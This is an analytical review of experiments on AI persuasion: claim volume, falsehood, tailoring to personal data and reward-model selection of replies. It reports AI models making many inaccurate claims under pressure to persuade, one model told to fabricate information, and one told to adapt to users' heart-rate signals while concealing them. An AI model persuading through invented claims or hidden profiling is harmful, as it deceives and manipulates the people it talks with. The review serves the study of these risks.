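Listeners may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. This is reasonable with people, since someone who can cite thirty pieces of evidence has usually studied the subject, but it works badly with an AI that can list thirty for almost any position.

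Finally, long messages that arrive at once may leave people less time to think of objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. They reason that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did over five to ten months. This evidence is weak, because the share the humans kept could have been anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

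An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing people 5, 10, 20 or 40 claims at the same pace and making some of them irrelevant. If irrelevant claims persuaded as well as relevant ones, people would be responding to quantity alone.

### An AI without facts

In their Canadian and Polish election experiments, Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs not to use facts. They measured the gap in candidate preference between people who had talked with an AI supporting one candidate and people whose AI supported the other.

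| Election | Gap with the normal AI | Gap with the no-facts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Arguing without facts cut the AI's effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. In Poland, supporters of Karol Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after an AI argued for Nawrocki without facts. They started near Nawrocki's end of the scale and had more room to move away from it than towards it, so this may not be a true backfire.

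But the instruction banned much more than facts. The AI had to keep its case general and avoid "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" and any other persuasion based on reasons. It also lacked the normal AI's instruction to answer objections. The experiment therefore shows that an AI needs reasons of some kind to persuade people well, but not whether twenty facts work better than one good argument.

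In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the AI was not noticeably worse at debunking when it was described as a human expert. This makes it less likely that people were persuaded mainly because they regard AI as neutral or unusually knowledgeable, and supports the view that evidence is important to persuasion.

### More claims, but less accurate ones

The fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the claims in the *Science* experiments accurate. But telling an AI to focus on information made its claims more numerous and less accurate. Each cell in the table gives the average under the other seven instructions, followed by the average under the information instruction.

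| Model, third *Science* experiment | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

When instructed to give more information, the newer GPT-4o went from making roughly seven accurate and two inaccurate claims per conversation to seventeen accurate and eleven inaccurate. Nearly half of the additional claims were inaccurate, compared with about a fifth of its claims under other instructions. The model seems to have run out of reliable material and kept making claims. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, we can be fairly confident that asking for more information caused the loss of accuracy.

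Accuracy also fell when the researchers combined the features that predicted the most persuasion. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent (about seven) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent (about one) across all conversations.

### Do false claims persuade more than true ones?

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* claims that AIs persuade equally well when they lie and when they tell the truth. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither the *Science* experiments nor the election experiments found inaccurate information to be more persuasive. They found only that inaccuracy tended to rise with persuasive power.

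To see how the researchers tested this, suppose each accurate claim adds *a* points and each inaccurate one adds *f*. With *A* accurate claims and *F* inaccurate ones, the total effect is

*aA* + *fF* = *a*(*A* + *F*) + (*f* − *a*)*F*.

If the total number of claims is fixed, replacing a true claim with a false one changes a message's persuasive effect by *f* − *a*, where *f* is what a false claim adds and *a* is what a true one adds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated this difference in each experiment and never found it significantly above zero. So there is no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones, but they could persuade just as well.

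The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than under the ordinary information instruction, a difference that chance could explain. The result is weak evidence of what determined lying would achieve, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the same experiment, training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without reducing persuasion.

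It is harder to say whether a false claim persuades as much as a true one. In the experiments against human persuaders, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² = 0.75 compared with 0.89). If inaccurate claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. But with 13 conditions, one or two unusual models could produce that difference.

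The four models in the table provide weak evidence that accuracy helps. Grok-3 made the most claims and the least accurate ones, and it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Under the information instruction, Grok-3 gained only 0.13 points for each additional claim, while GPT-4.5 gained 0.36. If we count only accurate claims, the models' gains are more similar, at about 0.3 to 0.5 points per claim. Perhaps some of Grok-3's false claims were too implausible to help, or 35 claims were more than people could take in.

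The evidence that pressure to supply more claims produces more false ones is much stronger than the evidence that falsehood itself persuades. If claims were more persuasive because they were false, making an AI accurate would always make it less persuasive. But if false claims are mostly a by-product of that pressure, developers trying to make AI persuasion less harmful may be able to remove many of them with little loss of persuasiveness, at least when the AI has enough true material to replace them.

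### Accuracy depends on the side

An AI can have more true material to use for one side of an argument than for the other. In the US presidential experiment, claims by the AI supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale than claims by the AI supporting Kamala Harris, although both were instructed to base their case on facts. The AIs supporting the more right-wing candidate were also less accurate in Poland, by about 6 points, and in Canada, by about 2. On legalising psychedelics, accuracy did not differ reliably between the two sides.

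Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants to check whether the American result was specific to one system. All 12 were less accurate when they argued for Trump.

An AI model did the fact-checking here too, so political bias in the model could have created the gap. The researchers tested the model on 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with one another. The researchers also showed the model's verdicts on 80 of the AI's statements to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every verdict. People may go along with a confident verdict, so independent ratings would have been a stronger test. Even so, bias seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 22.5 points.

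In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". A model with fewer accurate arguments for one candidate tends to use inaccurate ones instead, even if nobody asks it to lie. The inaccurate arguments didn't obviously make it less persuasive. The share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation supporting her, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one supporting him, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two AIs argued for different candidates, though, so this isn't a clean comparison of truth with falsehood.

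### Listeners rarely notice

False claims would be a handicap if people recognised them, but in the experiments against human persuaders, listeners' suspicions had almost no relation to how inaccurate their partner was. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared listeners' ratings of how far their partner had "lied or made things up" with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

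People are sometimes harder to fool. Quiz takers who were sure of an answer and heard Claude argue against it trusted Claude less on later questions. But few people know enough about pension costs or immigration figures to catch an error during a conversation, and a listener who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes has little time to check them.

This helps a propagandist arguing for a false conclusion make up for the shortage of true evidence. The AI can use the true claims available and then invent more, and most listeners won't judge it more harshly for the invented ones. An AI that had to stay truthful would run out of claims much sooner, which may be why an instruction to use only true claims weakened the case for conspiracy theories far more than the case against them.

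## Tailoring the argument to the person

If an AI knew which arguments would appeal to a listener, it might need only a few claims instead of 37. Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made this idea famous. It inferred people's personalities from their online behaviour and aimed adverts at their psychological weak points. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, think the firm probably exaggerated its success. People had to write every version of an advert then, whereas a language model can write a new one for each voter.

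### Three ways to tailor

The simplest way to tailor an argument is to signal that it is meant for the person receiving it, as the flood barrier assistant did with its analogies. A persuader can also match the content to the person's traits. An appeal for climate action might stress loyalty to the country for a conservative and fairness for a liberal. Or the persuader can answer reasons the person has already given, for example by discussing heating bills with someone who opposes net zero because of them.

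Tailoring an argument means choosing what to say, which is separate from choosing whom to contact. Working America gained its extra votes by choosing whom to contact, which would have helped even if its canvassers had said the same thing to everyone.

### What tailoring can add at best

Suppose a persuader has several messages and knows how far each one would move every person. If *e*(*i*, *m*) is the effect of message *m* on person *i*, the most that tailoring can add is

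average over people of [max over *m* of *e*(*i*, *m*)] − max over *m* of [average over people of *e*(*i*, *m*)].

The first part is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect of the best single message for everyone. For example, suppose message A works better on half of the audience and message B on the other half:

| What people receive | Effect on first half | Effect on second half | Average |
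|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 10 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| Message B for everyone | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| The better message for each half | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Perfect tailoring adds 2 points, but a persuader will sometimes guess wrong. If 70 percent of people get the right message, the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 points, so the gain shrinks to 0.8 points. If only 50 percent do, there is no gain.

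Now suppose that B moves the two halves by only 7 and 3 points. A is then better for both, so even a perfectly informed persuader would send A to everyone, and the average would stay at 8. Tailoring helps only when different messages work best on different people, so it doesn't help here, even though the first half is still easier to persuade than the second.

Such differences may be uncommon in politics. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research in which political messages moved different demographic groups by broadly similar amounts. It also cites a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues that found an advantage from tailoring to demographic and political attributes, but only on some issues.

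When one message is much stronger than the others, tailoring can reduce persuasion. Suppose message A moves one half of the audience by 10 points and the other half by 6, while message B moves them by 5 and 7. Sending A to everyone gives an average of 8, and perfect tailoring gives 8.5. But if the persuader picks the better message for each person only 70 percent of the time, the average falls to 7.6. Tailoring beats sending A to everyone only if the persuader picks correctly more than 83 percent of the time.

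### Studies that found gains

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant, with sides assigned at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate.

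| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a human who had no data | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2 percent compares GPT-4 with data against humans without data, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with an AI. It is easy to misread as the effect of tailoring alone. For instance, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) describe it as an "increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization" when they plan their own experiment in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. The researchers' other headline figure, that tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, is the same result in another form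 (1.812 / 2.812), so it also uses the human comparison. It leaves out ties.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were about 49 percent higher when GPT-4 had the data (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). That would be a large gain, but the evidence for it (p = 0.04) is much weaker than for the 81.2 percent, and only about 150 people debated each version.

The tailored and untailored arguments were worded very similarly, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the data to decide which points to raise. This would make sense because they limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of the three stages of the debate, which made the choice of argument important. The human debaters had the same data but did no better with it than without it, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read it and write a reply.

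The debate format may also have affected the result, because participants argued for the view opposite to their opponent's. Against every opponent except the tailored GPT-4, they tended to become more convinced of the side they were arguing. Part of the tailored AI's success may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves, which propagandists don't usually have to do.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote iPhone adverts for people at either end of several personality traits, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" or "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the advert written for extraverts, and openness and conscientiousness also predicted which advert people preferred. Agreeableness did not, in this experiment or in later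 ones. Across all seven experiments, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Only the last experiment compared tailored adverts with generic ones. The researchers already knew the personalities of 297 people from earlier surveys, and had ChatGPT write adverts aimed at each person's most unusual trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw a tailored advert rated it 0.43 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 than people who first saw a generic one. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip, though the interval for this figure barely excludes zero. For Nike trainers, neither difference was reliable. A weekend away probably gives a writer more to tailor than trainers do, since an advert can tell extraverts about the nightlife and careless people that they won't have to plan.

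Simchon and colleagues tested political adverts on British participants, who rated how persuasive each one was from 1 to 5. They matched adverts to people on openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things. For ten real Facebook adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. When ChatGPT rewrote adverts to suit people high or low in openness, the drop was only 0.03 points, and with GPT-3 the difference could be due to chance.

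The researchers argue that small effects matter at scale. They estimate that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000. But they count people as persuaded if they rate an advert above the middle of the scale, which can happen without any change of opinion.

Both sets of advert experiments also relied mainly on comparing well-matched messages with badly matched ones. In the first example above, that difference is 10 − 6 = 4 points, twice what tailoring adds over sending everyone the same message. The comparison can even show a gain when tailoring adds nothing. If a third message moved everybody by 10 points, matched messages would still beat mismatched ones by 4, but sending everyone the third message would work just as well as matching messages to personality.

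### Studies that found little or nothing

Hackenburg and Margetts did include a generic message. In a July 2023 experiment with 8,587 Americans, they had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words, each arguing for one of four political positions. Some people read a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Others read a message tailored to false facts, or the generic message, which GPT-4 wrote without any personal information. A control group read no message. The researchers told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring.

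| Issue | Untailored | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 points | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All four | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overall, the tailored messages persuaded slightly less than the untailored ones, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.23). That p-value implies an interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of tailoring, so a gain of several points is unlikely. Tailoring reliably reduced persuasion on China and NATO. It seemed to help on digital privacy, but the wrongly tailored messages did just as well, so fit with the reader can't have been the reason. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference.

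One explanation is that the same argument for sanctions works best on nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what each group believes. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that training on human feedback pushes models towards the most common view within a group. A message for Democrats might then reflect a stereotype that puts many of them off.

The most precise estimate comes from the *Science* experiments on British policies, where Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three methods of tailoring in conversation. One put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the AI's instructions. Another trained the AI on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party. The third gave all this information to a reward model, which chose the reply it predicted would persuade that person most. Across the three methods, tailoring added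 an average of 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single estimate was above 1.

Tailoring increased persuasion by about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation. Judging by the association between the number of claims and persuasion in the same experiments, one or two extra claims would add about as much. A propagandist who already has the data might as well use it, because tailoring is very easy for an AI, but would gain more by telling the AI to concentrate on facts.

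Smaller experiments have had similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for customised messages over a single generic one. In three of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, every participant received tailored answers, and a later analysis found that personalisation was the most effective strategy. But a fourth experiment included a group without personalisation and found no significant difference, as Yazan and colleagues point out. An AI may tailor its answers most when a conversation is already going well, or when it is also using other persuasive methods, so only an experiment that withholds tailoring from some participants can measure its effect.

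Tailoring doesn't guarantee persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts tailored to the profiles of American readers, on ten topics chosen because many people had changed their minds about them in the GPT-4 debates. The texts moved opinions no more than a neutral text did. The study had no untailored version for comparison, so tailoring may still have helped a weak text a little. A small model changed more minds after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments, although it used the readers' profiles both before and after the training.

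### When tailoring is wrong or obvious

Outside an experiment, persuaders often have to guess people's traits from what they click on or buy, so some messages will go to the wrong person. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested how such mismatches affect donations. Americans read six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity, and divided a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three included one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to somebody with the opposite profile.

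In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, generic ones 11.1 percent and wrongly tailored ones 11.0 percent. The gain from tailoring was reliable and worth about a quarter of a cent per post. The AI's posts were the same in both experiments, so the gain may have come from the human writers, who were now writing for people like themselves. All six posts competed for one small bonus, so the result shows that tailoring attracted a larger share of the money, not that it made people more generous.

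The risk is clearer in readers' ratings of the AI's posts. In the second experiment, generic posts scored 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, correctly tailored ones 4.93 and wrongly tailored ones 4.55. If these figures are right, tailoring would not have been worthwhile at any level of accuracy, because it gained nothing when correct and lost 0.39 points when wrong. Human writers' wrongly tailored posts were rated about as highly as their generic ones. GPT-4.5 may have followed its instructions more thoroughly than the human writers did, so that a post for a young, left-wing atheist looked very odd to an older churchgoer.

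Tailoring can also fail even when the facts about the person are correct. In the flood barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, with 407 British participants, the most persuasive assistant had a neutral tone and ignored people's backgrounds. Adding analogies based on their backgrounds made it about 7 points less effective at lowering their confidence in the experts. When the assistant also used a warm tone, with praise and emojis, it did about as well as the plain version. The choice of version did not detectably change what people decided. In every version, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

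The tailored assistant announced its tailoring with the phrase "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the person's field, which may have made people suspect that it wanted to persuade them. But other experiments suggest that knowing about tailoring changes little. Matz and colleagues told some participants that GPT-3 had written adverts for particular personalities, and this made little difference to their preferences. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political adverts matched to people's personalities kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

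It seems at least as likely to me that the analogies distracted people from the arguments, since they added about 21 words to each answer and contained nothing about the budget. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for differences in the answers' length and readability, the drop was no longer statistically significant, though the analogies caused those differences.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things:

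| Study | Tailored version compared with | Outcome | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Untailored GPT-4 in a debate | Agreement | Odds about 49% higher |
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Generic advert | Rating and stated spending | Gain for Rome, none reliable for trainers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Badly matched advert | Rating of the advert | Small gain |
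| Hackenburg and Margetts | Untailored message | Agreement | −1.4 points, could be chance |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Untailored conversation | Agreement | +0.43 points |
| Caffier and colleagues | Generic post | Share of a 10-cent bonus | None, then +2.6 percentage points |
| Yazan and colleagues | Same arguments without analogies | Loss of confidence in experts | −7 points with a neutral tone |

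People may cite *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) as evidence about tailoring, but neither of its two experiments compared a tailored advert with an untailored one. Both asked people to choose between an AI advert and a human one. In the first, both adverts were tailored to the reader's personality, and people chose the AI's 51.1 percent of the time. In the second, both used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as expert authority or popularity, and people chose the AI's 59.1 percent of the time. The difference doesn't show that AI is better at general appeals than at tailoring, because the second experiment also differed in other ways, such as using images.

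Research comparing AI with humans has the same gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found the two about equally persuasive, but only one of its 12 estimates, from the GPT-4 debates, involved a tailored AI.

Ratings of adverts are a poor measure of whether the adverts change people's minds. An extravert may enjoy an advert full of parties and still not want the phone it is selling. Simchon and colleagues defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions, but this means that ratings account for only about 17 percent of the variation in those attitudes or intentions.

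The kind of information used is more disputed. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality adverts, argued that Hackenburg and Margetts were bound to find nothing because they used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race and age strongly influence political attitudes and are the facts campaigns actually have. They also pointed out that they had measured changes in attitude. But they agreed that their result doesn't rule out gains from richer data or better methods.

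I don't think differences in the personal data given to the AI can explain most of the disagreement between studies. The GPT-4 debates used only six demographic facts and produced one of the largest gains. The *Science* experiments gave the AI each person's own reasons for their views, which should be more useful than their age or personality, but the gain was under half a point.

The gain was probably small partly because the AI can learn about a person during the conversation. Even without a profile, it can learn what bothers someone from their first reply, and in the *Science* experiments it had about seven turns to respond. A profile adds only what the AI would not have learned anyway. GPT-4 had less opportunity to learn about its opponent in the debates, where it wrote only a few sentences in three fixed stages, so a profile may have helped more there. This can't explain why tailoring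 failed in the 200-word messages, though, since those involved no conversation.

Chance can also distort the results of small experiments. The calculation that gave nearly 400 people per group for detecting a 3-point difference gives about 19,000 per group for a gain of 0.43 points. An experiment with 150 people in each group can reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more. If tailoring usually adds less than a point, an experiment of that size will mostly find no significant gain, and any significant gain it does find will be a large overestimate, as may have happened in the GPT-4 debates.

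For text conversations about policy with models like these, half a point is therefore a better guess at the effect of tailoring than the large gains in the debates. The AI would keep most of its persuasive effect if it knew nothing about the person beforehand. Stopping campaigns from buying personal data would do little to make their chatbots less persuasive, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

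### Months of chat history

In these experiments, the AI had only a few demographic facts, a personality score or a short written explanation, which is much less than a close friend knows. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can store information about their users, and after months of use they may have a record of someone's money worries, family arguments and past changes of mind. We can't infer from the *Science* result how persuasive an AI could be with that information.

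More information could still be hard to use. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a person's whole personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a single advert that suited the person, so they went back to using one trait at a time. They were using GPT-3.5, and current models would probably do better. Most of the other tailoring studies also used models well behind today's strongest, so their results may understate what AI can do with the same facts about a person.

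No one has isolated the effect of tailoring on belief in false conclusions. In the conspiracy experiments, every participant chose a theory and explained their doubts, so there was no untailored group. Tailoring could matter more for false conclusions than for policies. A campaign about net zero has to argue for net zero, but someone who only wants to spread distrust can tell one person about a stolen election and another about poisoned water. Tailoring helps when different people are persuaded by different things, and people probably differ more in which false story they find believable than in which argument for a tax they find convincing.

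An experiment could test whether tailoring makes an AI more persuasive, using volunteers who agree to share a year of their chat history. Some would talk with an AI that had read their own history, some with an AI that had read a stranger's, and some with an AI that had read nothing. Comparing the first two groups would show whether any gain in persuasion came from knowing the person or just from having more material to talk about.

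## Learning from each person's response

An AI can learn about someone from their chat history before it starts to argue. It can then learn what worked from how the person responds. They may concede a point, change the subject, give the reply a thumbs up or stop answering, all of which are outcome feedback. Advertisers also use outcome feedback, so it gives chatbots an advantage only if they can learn something from it that a broadcaster can't.

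### Three uses of feedback

An AI can change its arguments within a conversation, for example by dropping those about climate when someone says they only care about heating bills. It can remember months later that the same person conceded some points when it showed them cost estimates. Its operator can also train it on the reactions of thousands of people, which affects how it tries to persuade everyone who talks with it later.

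| Use of feedback | Whose responses it uses | What it changes | Closest broadcast equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing course | This listener's, in this conversation | The next reply | None |
| Remembering | This listener's, over months | The next conversation | None |
| Training | Thousands of earlier listeners' | All later conversations | Split test |

When an AI changes course or remembers what a person said, it adapts to that individual, because their own responses decide what they hear. Training is closer to a split test, in which an advertiser tries rival versions on similar groups. Polls are cruder, since a campaign can use them to see that opinion has moved but usually can't work out which message moved it.

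Training a chatbot can go further than a split test. The advert that wins a split test goes to everyone, or to everyone in some group, while a trained chatbot may have learned from other people's reactions that cost estimates work on people who mention bills, and use them only when the current listener does so.

### Adapting to a listener's pulse

Researchers can't easily test the value of adapting to people's replies by using an AI that ignores them, because it would seem broken. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, instead gave an AI feedback that people don't normally provide. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. It argued against opinions the participants had chosen, using at most two sentences at a time.

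In half of the conversations, the AI received a summary of how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied since its last message. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned only halfway through the session that the AI could read these signals.

Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the AI's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the AI's side with the signals, on a scale from 1 to 7 (95 percent interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards the AI's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. Once participants knew about the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. But they always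 found out at the midpoint, so the gap may have shrunk because they were tired of arguing.

An effect of 0.57 points would be about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, more than a whole conversation with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o produced in the British policy experiments. A rough reading of someone's pulse is unlikely to have that large an effect. The interval runs from about 1 to 18 points on the same scale, and the true effect is probably near the bottom.

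Wei, Qu and colleagues switched the signals and the instructions to adapt on and off together, so the instructions alone might have made the AI more persuasive. In a pilot test, judges noticed emotional adaptation 15 percent of the time when the AI had only the instructions and almost every time when it also had the signals. The signals therefore changed what the AI wrote, but the pilot didn't measure persuasion.

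The AI also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. On average, 68 percent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent when it didn't have the signals. When replies are limited to two sentences, a question may take up half the space for argument. Deep canvassing, which relies on questions, was the least persuasive strategy in the British experiments, so an AI that asked fewer questions might have been just as persuasive without heart-rate data. Giving the AI another participant's signals, with the same instructions, would show whether using the participant's own signals made any difference.

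### A model that predicts which reply will work

The *Science* experiments on British policies included a much larger test of training on people's reactions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model, which here means a second AI that predicts how much each possible reply will change the listener's mind. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with people's ratings before and after.
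2. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, after the second, and so on, so that the reward model would learn to judge conversations that were still going on.
3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next reply, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it harder for the model to memorise its examples instead of learning general patterns.
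4. In later experiments, the persuading AI wrote several candidate replies whenever the listener sent a message. The reward model scored them, and the listener saw only the winner. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

The reward model applied what it had learned from earlier participants to each reply in a new conversation. Its training had finished before that conversation began, so it did not learn from the person being persuaded.

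| Model | Effect without the reward model | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The reward model added an average of 2.32 points to the effect of the two Llama models, which are open (anyone can download them). It added much less to the companies' own frontier models, with an average of 0.63 points across the second and third experiments. Three OpenAI models gained nothing in the second experiment. The four frontier models in the table come from the third, where the average gain was 0.80 points.

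With the reward model's help, the smaller Llama was about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive AI. This is a little optimistic about the cost, because the reward model choosing Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosted. Today's open models are stronger than GPT-4o was, so one of them could probably replace it. The operator would also need conversations to train the reward model. Paying people for 56,283 nine-minute chats at about £12 an hour, the rate in the later experiments against human persuaders, would cost about £100,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a government.

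The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations. They discarded conversations by the weakest models and kept the quarter in which people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what their starting views and characteristics predicted. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Luck may explain why imitation failed. Suppose conversations truly differ in quality by 1 point, while individual ratings vary by 15 points for other reasons. The quarter of conversations with the best results would then be less than a tenth of a point better than average in true quality, because most would have succeeded by chance. The reward model learned from equally noisy results, but it could use patterns across all of them, including the failures.

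### The gain from choosing the best of twelve

A short calculation shows why the reward model helped some models more than others. Suppose the true effects of the candidate replies have a standard deviation of *σ* points, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with those effects. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the highest-scoring of *k* replies gains an average of

*c*(*k*) × *ρ* × *σ*,

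where *c*(*k*) is how many standard deviations the largest of *k* random draws typically lies above the average. For 12 draws it is about 1.63. If the replies vary by 1 point and the correlation is 0.3, the gain is 1.63 × 0.3 × 1, or about 0.5 points. The correlation matters because a high score is partly luck. When it is 0.3, a reply that scores one standard deviation above average is really only 0.3 standard deviations better.

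| Candidate replies | Standard deviations above average, *c*(*k*) | Gain if *ρ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

Writing eight times as many candidate replies raises the gain by only about half, whereas doubling the accuracy of the predictions or the variety of the replies would double it. If these single-reply gains added up over seven turns, choosing the best of 12 would gain 3.4 points per conversation, somewhat more than the 2.32 that the Llama models gained. They may not add up, because an argument that has already persuaded someone is less useful the second time.

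The formula also fits the researchers' explanation that frontier models gained little because they tend to write similar replies each time. If twelve replies are nearly the same, the best is hardly better than the worst. All the candidates also followed the same instruction, so the reward model could not, for example, choose a statistic over a story. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think letting it choose across strategies would probably work better.

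The Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation when the reward model chose their responses. In the same experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model must mostly have been selecting for something else, perhaps claims that fitted the conversation better. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned rose by 3.3 points out of 100. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, a much smaller drop than the 10 to 28 points that some models lost when told to concentrate on information.

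### Split tests, and what one person can teach

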